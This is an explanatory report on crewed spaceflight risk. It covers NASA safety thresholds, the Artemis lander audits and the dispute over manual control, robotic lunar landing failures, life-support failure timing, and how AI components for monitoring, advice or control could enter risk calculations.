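According to Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, the Shuttle's unknown and underappreciated dangers were at first at least three times as large as the known ones. If the same were true of a new capsule with a calculated risk of 1 in 270, which counts only known dangers, its real risk would be about 1 in 68. To be confident of a real risk of 1 in 270, NASA would need a calculated risk of 1 in 1,080. Dezfuli and colleagues propose that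 managers subtract a reserve for unknown dangers from the limit at the start, then reduce the reserve as flights accumulate. A capsule built from proven parts may need a much smaller reserve, as Delta did.

### Threshold and goal: the Artemis landings

NASA sets a safety threshold and a safety goal. The threshold is the highest risk it will tolerate on a system's early flights, and NASA uses it to decide whether to acquire the system. The goal is the lower risk it expects after years of improvement. Until the programme meets the goal, it must keep working on safety upgrades, though NASA's rules set no pace for them. Dezfuli and colleagues add a separate duty to make the system as safe as reasonably practicable, even when its risk is already well below the threshold. This duty closely resembles the British ALARP principle.

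NASA's inspector general examined the Artemis landers in March 2026. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* gives the report's thresholds for the chance of losing a crew as 1 in 40 for lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, from launch to splashdown. That leaves 1 in 120 for everything else, including the launch from Earth and the return. The report puts the risk for Apollo crews at 1 in 10.

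NASA's managers set these limits by deciding what risk is tolerable for each type of mission, rather than by calculating them as was done for Concorde. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework*, describe the current procedure, which includes estimating what level of risk is feasible for a mission concept. The threshold therefore depends partly on what engineers think they can build. This is hard to avoid for a journey that people have made only a few times, but it makes the threshold a weaker check on the engineers.

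A threshold that is tolerable for two landings would be a poor rule for a regular service, because at a risk of 1 in 30 per mission, the chance of losing at least one crew rises from 6.6 per cent over two missions to 29 per cent over ten. This is why NASA also sets a stricter goal. But if risk halves only about every 40 flights, a programme that lands once or twice a year will reduce it only slowly through experience, so most of the improvement has to come from analysis and testing.

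The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* found gaps in testing and in the analysis of crew survival. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* adds that the uncrewed demonstration flights depart from the principle of testing a vehicle as it will fly. It also reports that the inspector general doubted whether SpaceX's Starship would meet the requirement for manual control. Realistic test flights are one of the few ways to discover a danger nobody has listed. In February 2026, NASA added a mission in Earth orbit to test one or both landers before anyone lands in them.

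NASA also has no means of rescuing a crew from the Moon. In the invented event tree, removing repair and rescue raises the chance of a loss from 1 in 850 to 1 in 100.

### Comparison with airliners

A 210-day mission lasts 5,040 hours, so the commercial crew limit converts to

(1 / 270) / 5,040 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

| Aviation figure | Per flight hour | NASA's limit compared with it |
|---|---|---|
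| One catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ | About 700 times higher |
| All catastrophic conditions caused by aircraft systems | 10⁻⁷ | About 7 times higher |
| Serious accidents from every cause, 1960s record | 10⁻⁶ | Slightly lower |

The first comparison is misleading because it compares a total for the spacecraft with one of about 100 shares of the aircraft's total. The second compares two totals, but it still makes the spacecraft look riskier than it should, because the aviation figure covers only aircraft systems while NASA's includes debris and crew error. In the third comparison, both figures cover a wide range of causes, but the aviation record is out of date.

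However, averaging over 5,040 hours understates the risk during ascent and entry, because the spacecraft spends most of those hours docked and nearly inactive. If the phases covered by the combined ascent and entry limit last four hours in all, 1 in 500 equals 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 700 times the mission average. The FAA forbids manufacturers to average a landing risk over a long flight for the same reason.

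A traveller may care more about the risk per trip than the risk per hour. On a ten-hour flight, an airliner at the limit for all its systems combined has a one in a million chance of catastrophe. The astronaut's risk of 1 in 270 is about 3,700 times higher.

### Why NASA accepts more risk, and the objections

The public consequences depend mostly on the number of flights. At NASA's hourly limit, the airliner fleet in the earlier example would have about 44 catastrophes in its 60 million flight hours. With two station missions a year, a 1 in 270 risk per mission would mean losing a crew about once every 135 years.

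Another reason is that every crewed programme has limits on mass, volume, cost and schedule, as NASA acknowledges. NASA warns that extra backup equipment can make a spacecraft less safe by adding complexity. Astronauts are also volunteers who understand rockets, unlike most airline passengers, and a mission may serve a purpose that no safer journey could. Even so, the limit is high compared with those for other work. One station mission in a year carries nearly four times the yearly risk that HSE treats as the maximum for a British worker, and a Moon landing at the threshold carries 33 times that maximum.

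Consent is the weakest part of this defence because it depends on people knowing the risk. In the Shuttle's early years, managers' and engineers' estimates of that risk differed by a factor of 1,000. *Challenger*'s crew included a schoolteacher. Behnken and Hurley could judge the design for themselves, but a later passenger with a few months' training would have to trust the risk estimate.

The argument from weight is also incomplete, because a mass limit depends on the choice of rocket and the size of the budget. Some of the risk that appears to come from physical limits therefore comes from a decision about money. That decision isn't necessarily wrong, but NASA should defend it as a decision about money. The small number of flights is a sound reason for society to tolerate a higher rate of crew loss, but it doesn't lower the risk to the four people on board.

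### Where software and AI enter the calculation

The Shuttle assessment covered equipment failures, leaks, debris and other external events, structural failures and human errors. That list does not include software, and leaving out an event has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

In its 2010 requirements, NASA acknowledged that it is very difficult to prove that complex software has no hazardous behaviour, so the spacecraft must be able to limit the harm if such behaviour occurs. How it does so depends on the time to effect, which is how long the crew has before the failure harms them. The crew must also be able to override high-level automation, unless taking over would itself cause a catastrophe. A spacecraft can satisfy these design rules without anyone estimating the probability that its software will fail.

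NASA requires companies to show by simulation, with 90 per cent confidence, that the vehicle has a 99.73 per cent chance of staying controllable. If no simulated flight fails, 852 runs are enough. This standard still allows loss of control on 1 flight in 370, which is more than the whole allowance for ascent and entry, so meeting it does not establish that the vehicle meets the limit on losing a crew. More runs take little computing, and a learned controller could be tested this way as easily as a conventional one. But a simulator tests only the conditions its builders include, and few would have included a hole in the wing before one destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

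An AI is easiest to include in the calculation when it takes over a step already in the event tree. Suppose an AI examines the inspection pictures in the invented event tree. It misses 10 per cent of serious damage in tests but 30 per cent in orbit, where the light and the damage look different. The chance of losing the crew rises from 1 in 850 to 1 in 318, so this one scenario uses up most of a 1 in 270 allowance. Analysts can see this increase in the calculation only if someone has measured the AI's error rate under orbital conditions.

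Harmful actions that an AI takes without being asked are harder to include in a risk estimate. Benjamin and colleagues note that analysts do not usually model the equivalent human mistakes, which they call errors of commission, because they are unanticipated and have unpredictable results. The Shuttle team did model them for one well-defined task. It estimated the chance of crew error during entry with a standard method, then revised the estimate with data from real and simulated landings. Engineers could treat a learned component the same way if its task is as narrow as a landing.

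An AI component with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the crew per mission would fit within NASA's allowance of 1 in 270, using less than 3 per cent of it. Its hourly rate, 2 × 10⁻⁸, would still be 20 times the airliner limit for a single catastrophic condition. By the rule of three, showing that the component met the 1 in 10,000 figure would take 30,000 realistic simulated missions without a fatal error.

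## Lunar landing: automated navigation and manual control

The lander is the largest contributor to the risk of losing the crew on an Artemis landing mission, according to New Space Economy's summary of the inspector general's March 2026 audit. A computer normally flies the lander down, but NASA requires that the astronauts be able to take over. NASA and SpaceX, which is building the Starship lander, disagree about whether Starship will meet that requirement.

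### How a lander finds its way down

The Moon has no air to slow a spacecraft and no satellite navigation accurate enough to guide one to the ground. A lander therefore has to brake with its engines and work out its own position by combining several kinds of measurement.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Starting from a known position in orbit, the computer adds up these measurements to estimate where the lander is now. Small errors add up too. For a constant error in the measured acceleration,

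position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

An error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity, puts the estimate 180 metres out after ten minutes.

The computer can correct this drift by matching craters in camera images to a map made from orbit, a method called terrain-relative navigation. The method depends on lighting, because shadows can make a crater look quite different from the same crater on the map. A radar or laser altimeter measures height above the ground.

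A program called a filter blends all these measurements, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. It also rejects any reading too far from its own estimate, because sensors sometimes give false readings. In April 2023 this safeguard led to the crash of the first lander built by the Japanese company ispace. The lander crossed a crater rim where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the altimeter correctly measured the sudden increase in height. The software treated the altimeter as faulty and relied on its own estimate. It slowed the lander for touchdown about 5 kilometres too high, where the fuel ran out. Ispace had changed the landing site during development, and its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new approach.

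In the last few hundred metres, some landers also scan for boulders and slopes too small to appear on the orbital map. A camera or laser scanner produces a hazard map, which marks each small patch of ground as safe or unsafe, and the computer steers towards a safe area. The Artemis crews will need this more than the Apollo crews did. Spaceflight Now reports slopes of up to 20 degrees near the south pole, while NASA's tilt limit for the landers is 8 degrees. At 8 degrees, the top of the 52-metre Starship would be about 7 metres to one side of its base.

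The established methods for all these tasks are conventional: engineers write the rules for matching craters, blending measurements and calculating slopes. Researchers have also trained neural networks to recognise craters and mark hazards, since the effects of shadow are hard to capture in rules. Even a very accurate network could be inadequate for the second task. Suppose it wrongly marks one patch in 10,000 as safe, and the lander needs an area of 400 patches. If the errors are independent, the chance of a hidden hazard in that area is

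1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 3.9 per cent, or about 1 in 26

That is more than the 1 in 40 chance of losing the crew that NASA tolerates for lunar operations, though landing with a leg on a rock would not always be fatal.

### The record of robotic landers

The table lists 13 robotic missions that landed or crashed on the Moon between January 2019 and June 2025. It leaves out spacecraft that failed earlier in the journey.

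| Lander | Date | Outcome | Navigation or guidance cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang'e 4 (China) | January 2019 | Success | None |
| Beresheet (Israel, private) | April 2019 | Crashed | An inertial unit failed, and the attempt to restart it led to an engine shutdown |
| Chandrayaan-2 (India) | September 2019 | Crashed | Errors built up during braking, and software limited how fast the lander could turn to correct them |
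| Chang'e 5 (China) | December 2020 | Success | None |
| Hakuto-R Mission 1 (Japan, private) | April 2023 | Crashed | Software rejected correct altitude readings |
| Luna-25 (Russia) | August 2023 | Crashed before its planned descent | Accelerometers were not on, so the engine burned too long |
| Chandrayaan-3 (India) | August 2023 | Success | None |
| SLIM (Japan) | January 2024 | Landed about 55 metres from its target, on its nose | None; an engine failed |
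| Odysseus (US, private) | February 2024 | Tipped over | Nobody had enabled the laser altimeter before launch |
| Chang'e 6 (China) | June 2024 | Success | None |
| Blue Ghost (US, private) | March 2025 | Success | None |
| Athena (US, private) | March 2025 | Tipped over in a crater | Noisy laser altimeter; low sun made craters hard to match |
| Resilience (Japan, private) | June 2025 | Crashed | Laser altimeter gave usable readings too late |

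Five missions succeeded, three landers ended up on their side or nose, and five crashed. Before 2025, no private company had landed a spacecraft on the Moon intact and upright, according to a Space Daily headline (2026). Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost broke that pattern and operated through 346 hours of lunar daylight. *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch* (Dinner, 2026) describes it as the first completely successful commercial Moon landing.

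A failure rate of 8 in 13 is a poor guide to the risk to a crew. NASA paid roughly $100 million for Blue Ghost's flight, whereas its Office of Inspector General projects spending of more than $18 billion on the crewed lander programme through fiscal year 2030. Small landers often have no spare for a critical sensor, while NASA requires a crewed lander to survive any single failure at minimum. NASA also accepted from the start that some of the private robotic landers it hired would fail. Tipping over would also be more serious with a crew aboard, because they might survive but would have no way to take off.

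The causes of the failures are more relevant to crewed landers than the failure rate is. Navigation or guidance problems contributed to seven of the eight failures, and problems with altimeters or the software reading them contributed to four. None of the known causes involved a learned component. Some were ordinary oversights, such as an altimeter left disabled, which a bigger budget does not automatically prevent.

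A few successful landings are also weak evidence of reliability. China landed three times out of three, but a lander that fails more than half the time could do that with some luck. SpaceX and Blue Origin must each land once without a crew before astronauts use their landers. By the rule of three, it would take about 120 successful landings in a row to show from tests alone that the probability of failure is below 1 in 40.

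### What NASA means by manual control

In its technical requirements for crewed spacecraft, NASA (2023) defines manual control as the crew's ability to bypass automation and control the spacecraft directly. The crew must be able to control the spacecraft's path and the direction it points. NASA makes an exception for early in a launch from Earth, when the rocket can deviate so little from its planned path that manual control would have no benefit.

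The astronauts must be able to choose any path the spacecraft can fly. A screen that offers three landing sites picked by the automatic guidance does not meet this requirement. The crew can use a throttle that moves many valves at once instead of operating each valve themselves, and a computer can turn their commands into engine movements. At a minimum, they must be able to bypass the guidance and send commands to the flight control system. NASA considers a separate flight control system the most robust solution, because it would still work if the main one failed.

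The standard also requires displays, instruments or windows that show the crew what the spacecraft is doing. When nothing has failed, the spacecraft's handling under crew control must earn one of the three best grades on the ten-point scale that test pilots use. The spacecraft must survive at least one accidental action by an operator, even after a part has failed. The crew must be able to abort a lunar landing without help from Earth, and NASA's goal is for this to be possible throughout the descent.

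None of these requirements includes a probability. A lander can therefore meet the limit on the probability of losing a crew and still fail the manual-control requirement. According to New Space Economy, the audit found that current estimates put Starship within the limit.

### The disagreement over Starship

The auditors found that NASA's tracking of Starship's manual-control risk showed "a worsening trend". SpacePolicyOnline quotes their concern that automation may become the only way to land if NASA and SpaceX do not agree on a solution before the critical design review, which settles the design before final construction. Changing the design afterwards would be expensive and slow, so SpaceX might ask NASA to waive the manual-control requirement.

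NASA previously gave SpaceX a manual-control waiver for Crew Dragon, which ArcaMax reports has made all its station dockings autonomously. SpaceX had by then flown the cargo version of Dragon for years, but Starship will have no comparable record of lunar landings. The auditors recommended that NASA review the earlier waiver for lessons, and NASA agreed. Blue Origin had not yet made key decisions about manual control on Blue Moon.

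The planned uncrewed landings will leave much of the crewed design untested. NASA does not require the test landers to carry life support, airlocks or, in Starship's case, the elevator that takes astronauts between the cabin and the ground about 35 metres below. The test landers will therefore have a different mass from the crewed ones. They also need less propellant, so they will not test the full series of refuelling flights. Blue Moon has to lift off from the Moon and reach orbit, but Starship only has to lift off. Neither company has to demonstrate the whole return, including docking. An uncrewed landing also cannot test whether astronauts would take over correctly.

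Daleo reports in *Watchdog* that NASA has "ruled out" developing a way to rescue stranded crews on the early missions. According to New Space Economy, NASA officials cited the expense of keeping spare spacecraft ready and the need for extra supplies, a quick rescue launch and a safe place for the crew to wait.

#### What has changed since

In February 2026, after the auditors had written their report, NASA added a test mission. It is now called Artemis III, a name once meant for the first landing, and will take four astronauts into Earth orbit in 2027. *NASA'S Human Landing System* (Creech) shows it docking with test versions of both landers, followed by crewed landings in early and late 2028. NASA has not chosen the lander for the first landing. Wall (2026) reported in *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* that, by late October, NASA had not set a firm launch date for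 Artemis III either.

The extra mission can reveal problems with docking, communications and the cabin, but the main questions about landing will remain because it cannot test an altimeter over rough ground or a pilot's view through moon dust.

The schedule remains tight. GAO's *NASA* (2026), the July review of major projects by Congress's audit office, reported that SpaceX was more than a year behind its original dates for the critical design review and the uncrewed landing. Blue Origin planned its critical design review for December 2026, but its New Glenn rocket had exploded on the launch pad in May. Also in May, even after the new plan, NASA OIG, the inspector general's office, still described the agency and SpaceX as at odds over manual control.

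### Does an override make a landing safer?

Nearly all the astronauts and analog astronauts in Anderson's survey wanted a manual override. An override lowers the risk only if the crew notices that the automation is going wrong, understands the problem, has time to act and then flies better than the automation would have.

A crew might well have noticed the failure that destroyed ispace's first lander, because anyone at a window would have seen that the ground was still kilometres below. A gradual drift towards a steep slope would be harder to spot, especially if low sun misled the crew's eyes as well as the cameras. Crews can fail to understand a problem even when the warnings are unmistakable, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

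The time available depends on height and speed. Suppose a false altitude reading keeps an invented lander descending at 20 metres per second when it should be slowing down. At full power, its engines can slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second, so it needs 133 metres to stop:

20² / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 133 metres

If the fault appears at 500 metres, the crew has about 18 seconds before full braking must begin, and at 300 metres it has about 8 seconds. One Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS. A lunar crew that slow would survive the fault at 500 metres but not at 300.

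Some evidence suggests that astronauts can land well by hand. According to The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*, the inspector general noted that crews used manual control on all six Apollo landings. On Apollo 11, Neil Armstrong flew past a boulder field that the computer was heading for. However, Apollo's computer had no camera or hazard map, so the crew did work that a modern lander's sensors are meant to do. Six safe landings are also compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent.

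Shuttle commanders flew the final approach by hand on all 133 flights that returned safely, after days or weeks without gravity. That puts their failure rate below about 1 in 44 by the rule of three. It was probably much lower, since NASA's risk assessment put the chance of losing a Shuttle to crew error during entry at 1 in 1,220. But the commanders landed on a prepared runway after extensive practice in an aircraft that imitated the Shuttle. A lunar crew will land on unfamiliar ground, and weightlessness can disturb the sense of balance that helps people judge tilt and motion.

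In a more recent case, several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner during its 2024 test flight as the capsule approached the space station with two astronauts aboard. ArcaMax credits manual control with helping them, and NASA confirms that the mission regained control before docking. Flight controllers also restarted some of the thrusters, so manual control was only part of the recovery. A capsule near the station can usually back away while people on Earth study the problem, whereas a lander close to the ground has only seconds to respond.

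#### When unneeded takeovers cancel the benefit

An override also lets the crew interrupt a landing that would have gone well. The overall risk is

P(loss) = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × u × m

Here a is the chance that the automation would crash the lander if left alone, and s is the chance that the crew prevents that crash. u is the chance that the crew takes over when they don't need to, and m is the chance that they then crash.

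In a hypothetical lander, the crew notices 90 per cent of fatal faults and understands 80 per cent of those it notices. It has enough time to act on 70 per cent of the faults it understands, and it lands safely in 90 per cent of those cases. Multiplying these rates gives an s of 45 per cent, so the crew prevents fewer than half of the crashes even though each step usually succeeds. The table assumes that a crew crashes in 5 per cent of unneeded takeovers.

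| Automation alone | Crew takes over only when needed | Crew also takes over needlessly on 1 good landing in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 31 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 183 | 1 in 96 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,830 | 1 in 180 |

With poor automation, a manual override makes landings safer despite some unneeded takeovers. When the automation crashes once in 100 landings, those takeovers cancel the benefit. With the best automation in the table, the override makes a landing more than five times as dangerous as it would be without one.

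These results depend heavily on how well the crew flies. If only 0.5 per cent of unneeded takeovers ended in a crash, the last figure in the middle row would improve from 1 in 96 to 1 in 168. The case for an override therefore depends partly on good handling and regular practice, and an override that the crew has hardly practised may add risk even if it meets the requirement. The Space Review reports that GAO was already worried in 2025 that Starship's delays would leave astronauts with too little time or inadequate facilities to train on its controls.

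Letting the crew choose a new landing spot while the automation keeps flying would reduce the danger. This would work well for avoiding a boulder field, and the crew could not lose control by steering badly. It would not have saved ispace's lander, because guidance that uses the wrong altitude will fly the descent incorrectly to any spot. Most of the robotic failures since 2019 began in navigation or guidance, which supports NASA's refusal to count choosing a landing spot as manual control and suggests that the crew's instruments should not depend on the same altimeter as the automation.

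An override is most justified on a lander's first few landings, when nobody knows which row of the table it belongs in. Waiving the requirement would make more sense after a long series of automatic landings, as with Dragon's cargo flights. Under the present plan, Starship may have landed on the Moon only once before it carries a crew there.

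## Spacecraft life support: how long the crew has after a failure

A fault during a lunar landing leaves the crew only seconds to respond. Life support usually allows more time, because the air in the cabin and the water in the tanks last for a while after the equipment stops. The crew has that long to find and correct the fault, including one caused by an AI.

| What the system controls | Effect of a failure | Typical time before serious harm |
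|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Too little oxygen reaches the blood; in a near-vacuum, people pass out | Seconds for a large hole, hours for a small leak |
| Oxygen | Too little clouds judgement and then causes unconsciousness; too much feeds fires | Hours |
| Carbon dioxide | Headache, breathlessness and confusion, then unconsciousness | Hours |
| Temperature | Equipment overheats or coolant freezes; people suffer later | Minutes to hours for equipment |
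| Water | Dehydration | Days |

### Time to effect

Hodson, Loveless and colleagues (2024), in *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems*, explain that a spacecraft has to suppress a failure automatically when the time to effect (how long the crew has before the failure harms them) is too short for anyone to detect it and step in.

*Cabin Environment Physics Risk Model*, by Mattenberger and Mathias, describes a capsule in which four people share 16 cubic metres of air at sea-level pressure and 24°C. Together they breathe out 0.247 kg of carbon dioxide and use 0.235 kg of oxygen every hour.

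Suppose the scrubber stops. Carbon dioxide starts at a partial pressure (its share of the total pressure) of 0.4 kilopascals (kPa), and the crew is lost if it reaches 6 kPa. The gas law gives the mass of carbon dioxide that the cabin can still take up:

mass = (pressure rise × volume × molar mass) / (gas constant × temperature)

= (5,600 × 16 × 0.044) / (8.314 × 297) ≈ 1.6 kg

At 0.247 kg an hour, the crew has about 6.5 hours.

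Suppose the hull leaks instead. The cabin holds about 19 kg of air, which escapes at 10 kg an hour at first and more slowly as the pressure drops. If nothing replaces the lost air, oxygen falls from 22.3 kPa to the lower limit of 15.9 kPa in about 35 minutes.

| Failure | Limit reached | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubber stops | Carbon dioxide at 6 kPa | 6.5 hours |
| Scrubber stops, with a looser limit | Carbon dioxide at 10 kPa | 11 hours |
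| Oxygen supply stops | Oxygen at 15.9 kPa | 5.7 hours |
| Leak of 10 kg an hour, no air added | Oxygen at 15.9 kPa | 35 minutes |
| Leak of 100 kg an hour, no air added | Oxygen at 15.9 kPa | 4 minutes |

The hole that causes the last leak is only about three times as wide as the one before it. Doubling the cabin's volume would double every time in the table. Mattenberger and Mathias use both carbon dioxide limits, one for their general model and the stricter one for a study of scrubber failures. The choice of limit changes the calculated time by more than four hours.

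The crew can't use all of this time, because their thinking becomes impaired well before they reach a lethal limit. The calculation also assumes that the air mixes perfectly. In weightlessness warm air does not rise, so if the fans stop as well, exhaled carbon dioxide can collect around a sleeping astronaut's head.

### Can the crew get home first?

Mattenberger and Mathias built their model at NASA's Ames Research Center to correct the common shortcut in risk assessments of assuming that the crew dies the moment a life support function fails. The model tracks oxygen, nitrogen and carbon dioxide until one of them crosses a limit, and compares that time with the four hours that the longest return from Earth orbit takes.

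The spacecraft can gain time after a leak by replacing the lost air from its tanks, which start with about 212 kg of oxygen and nitrogen, 11 times the mass of the air in the cabin. With full tanks, the crew survives a leak of 10 kg an hour, roughly that of a quarter-inch relief valve stuck open, for 5.88 hours, compared with 35 minutes if nothing replaces the air. The crew can get home as long as 60 per cent of the gas remains, and 88 per cent is left at the end of a normal mission.

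If the scrubber fails, the system adds gas until the relief valve opens and vents some of the carbon dioxide with the cabin air. In the model, this gives the crew enough time to return no matter when the scrubber fails, even if it fails completely.

Life support was the second-largest contributor to the risk of losing the crew under the old assumption, but the sixth-largest with the model. With the model, a fourth power supply also reduced the risk far more per kilogram than spare valves against leaks, which had looked like the best use of extra mass. An assumption that seems cautious can therefore make a spacecraft more dangerous by leading designers to back up the wrong systems.

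In the model, the cabin protected the crew in every leak case considered. Mattenberger and Mathias lowered this to 99 per cent, a judgement that allows for the difficulty of carrying out unusual procedures. The model also assumes that the sensors are perfect and that the abort starts without any delay for detection. In the simple scrubber calculation, a fault that nobody notices for three hours leaves the crew 3.5 hours, which is too little for a four-hour return.

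Farther from Earth, the time before a failure harms the crew has to exceed the time needed for a repair, because the crew cannot return soon enough. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, notes that a crew three or four weeks into a Mars mission would need about a year to get back.

### What a spacecraft must survive

NASA's standard for crewed spacecraft, NASA-STD-8719.29, sets both a probability limit and a minimum number of failures the spacecraft must survive. The minimum is one failure without a catastrophic event, though the design and safety analysis may call for more. As with airliners, a designer cannot avoid this minimum by claiming that a part is too reliable to fail.

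NASA does not count emergency equipment, such as breathing masks and fire extinguishers, towards this tolerance, because a fire can overwhelm an extinguisher. But an early return using the spacecraft's normal systems may count. In Earth orbit, a capsule with 6.5 hours of breathable air and a four-hour return might therefore satisfy the rule with a single scrubber. The same capsule on the way to Mars would need a second scrubber or a repair the crew could finish in time.

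Some parts of a spacecraft, such as the hull, cannot have a backup, so NASA exempts the main structure, the walls of pressure vessels and pressurised pipes from the requirement to have one. Engineers must instead follow approved standards and build in safety margins. This approach, called designing for minimum risk, includes stronger materials, tighter control of manufacturing, and extra tests and inspections. For other hazards that a backup cannot control, an exemption needs the agreement of NASA's independent technical authorities and of the director of the Johnson Space Center, who accepts the risk on the crew's behalf.

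Software gets no such exemption, because *HR-31*, a page of NASA's software handbook, does not accept design for minimum risk as a way to control software failures. Careful development is mandatory, but it can only support a request to waive the rule for a specific hazard. The distinction makes sense because software has no equivalent of a wall's thickness, which an engineer can increase to hold measurably more pressure.

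NASA is mainly concerned that computers running the same program may all fail together when they meet the same unexpected condition. It prefers a different kind of backup, such as a second program written from separate requirements or a manual control that bypasses the software. A manual control that sends its commands through the faulty program may fail with it. Different kinds of hardware can also fail together. If a reusable scrubber and a stock of chemical canisters both depend on the same power cable, a break in that cable could disable both.

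A system without a backup also counts as failure-tolerant if it can recover before the time to effect runs out. If a scrubber's computer crashes and takes ten minutes to restart, the crew has hours to spare. The same restart would be too slow for a computer that has to seal off a module when a leak gives the crew four minutes.

### The failure hypothesis

No design survives every possible fault, so NASA asks designers to write down which faults theirs is meant to survive. This document, the failure hypothesis, divides all possible failures into those the system should tolerate and those it should not, according to NASA's *Key Considerations When Developing Avionics for Safety-Critical Systems* (2024). The hypothesis covers how many failures may happen, what kind, and how close together. The examples below are for a computer that runs a scrubber.

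| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing output | The computer sends no fan speed |
| Wrong output that looks valid | It slows the fan while carbon dioxide is rising |
| Action without cause | It opens a vent to space during normal operation |
| Wrong order | It opens the scrubber to space before closing the side facing the cabin |
| Wrong time | It switches the air flow a few seconds late |
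| Different errors for different observers | Two computers receive different readings from one sensor |

Hodson and colleagues warn that designers sometimes consider only the mildest type of failure, in which a function stops. If a scrubber stops, the crew has 6.5 hours, but if it opens a large enough path to space, they have four minutes.

Their guidance is mainly about physical faults, such as worn parts and radiation damage. If one of three computers is damaged, the other two can outvote it. But if all three run the same learned controller on the same readings, they will produce the same wrong fan speed, and the vote will pass it on. A check for impossible values would not catch the error either, because the fan speed is normal but set at the wrong time.

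A designer who wants to use a learned controller could assume that it may send any command at any time, and build the rest of the system so that no command can kill the crew before someone or something corrects it. Alternatively, the designer could claim that the controller will never send certain commands, but this requires evidence.

That evidence would be hard to produce. Hodson and colleagues expect a mathematical proof for the basic algorithms that a failure-tolerant design relies on. If an algorithm is too complex to prove, a designer may argue from simulations or a long flight record, but neither covers every input, so NASA has to agree that they are enough. The flight record counts only if the algorithm is unchanged, so a retrained controller could not use its earlier record. If an error could quickly be catastrophic, NASA may demand protection against it however improbable it seems.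 The first approach is therefore much more promising for now.

A backup computer depends on error detection, which is less reliable than it may appear. Analysts typically assume that built-in self-tests and watchdog timers, which restart a computer that stops responding, catch fewer than half of failures. Hodson and colleagues modelled a computer with one backup and found that assuming the backup detects every failure of the first computer made the pair look 62 per cent more reliable over a year than assuming imperfect detection.

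### How often something urgent goes wrong

Flight records show how often a crew is likely to need these protections. The International Space Station has had about 1.7 significant anomalies a year that needed urgent diagnosis by experts on the ground, according to Buckland, Parisi and colleagues in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*. The rate was three to four a year while the station was new. Significant anomalies occurred on 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions. Vera puts the Apollo total at 362 anomalies, 35 of them significant.

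These figures cover the whole vehicle, not just life support, and they count problems, not deaths. Nobody has died aboard the station. A Mars ship may be simpler than the station, or less proven, so its rate could differ. At the station's average rate, a three-year mission would have about five urgent problems and a less than 1 per cent chance of having none.

An agency could turn this into a threshold. If it allowed a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew to such problems over the mission, and expected five of them, the crew and its equipment could fail fatally on no more than about 1 problem in 500. By the rule of three, showing this would take 1,500 realistic practice emergencies in a row without a fatal mistake.

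The station's crew relies on more than 80 experts, with over 600 years of combined experience, who watch the data around the clock. The astronauts usually don't see most of that data. The station averaged 29 alarms a year of the class that calls for immediate action, and there were about 17 such alarms for each problem that needed urgent diagnosis. Vera describes the response procedures as only "one failure deep", so after a second failure the experts have to work out what to do.

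### Why diagnosis has to move on board

Signals can take up to about 20 minutes each way (22 by NASA's figure), so a crew near Mars could wait 40 minutes after the alarm for the first advice from Earth, even if the experts answered instantly. By then, an unchecked leak of 10 kg an hour would have taken the cabin in the example past the limit. With a failed scrubber, the crew would have time for at most nine rounds of message and reply with Earth.

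*Extreme Problem Solving II* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) applied this delay to a real failure. On 11 December 2013, a cooling pump on the station shut down because its fluid was too cold, putting about half of the station's equipment at risk of overheating. Controllers began restarting the pump within minutes. The valve they had commanded to bypass the cooling had jammed, and after half an hour they realised that the fluid was still too cold. They tried workarounds for days before astronauts replaced the pump module on a spacewalk.

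On the way to Mars, the experts would see readings taken 30 minutes after the shutdown only at 50 minutes, and their explanation would reach the crew at 70 minutes. Parisi and colleagues judge that the crew would have to start recovering the pump within the first hour. The four crew members would have to sort through more than 30 alarms, decide which equipment to switch off and find the jammed valve. If they missed the valve, they might restart the pump and believe the loop was safe while the cold fluid froze a heat exchanger and caused an ammonia leak. Controllers on Earth could not fix the valve remotely, because they avoid sending commands to a spacecraft whose current state they don't know.

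NASA's standard already requires the functions that keep a crew alive to work without contact with Earth. NASA has also practised handing some of the work to astronauts. Frank, Iverson and colleagues report in *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station* an experiment in which astronauts managed a water quality analyser and a set of support computers. A failure of either system would not have endangered anyone within minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about emergencies. Controllers on Earth will still be useful for slower problems and for checking the crew's conclusions afterwards.

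### Three roles for AI

An AI could take over part of this work by watching the data, advising the crew or operating the equipment. The harm an error can do depends on the AI's role.

| Role | Example | Dangerous failure | Remaining protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watches the scrubber and raises an alarm | Misses a fault, or gives so many false alarms that the crew ignores it | A separate conventional alarm |
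| Advising on a repair | Suggests why the scrubber stopped | Sends the crew to the wrong part while time runs out | The crew's own checks, if there is time |
| Direct control | Sets the fans and valves | Opens a path to space | An automatic safety lock, or an override |

#### Monitoring

If the conventional alarms stay in place, a monitor that fails leaves the crew no worse off than they would be without it. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) tested an AI that correctly recognised a spacecraft power system's operating condition in all 50 test tasks, but 50 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 per cent.

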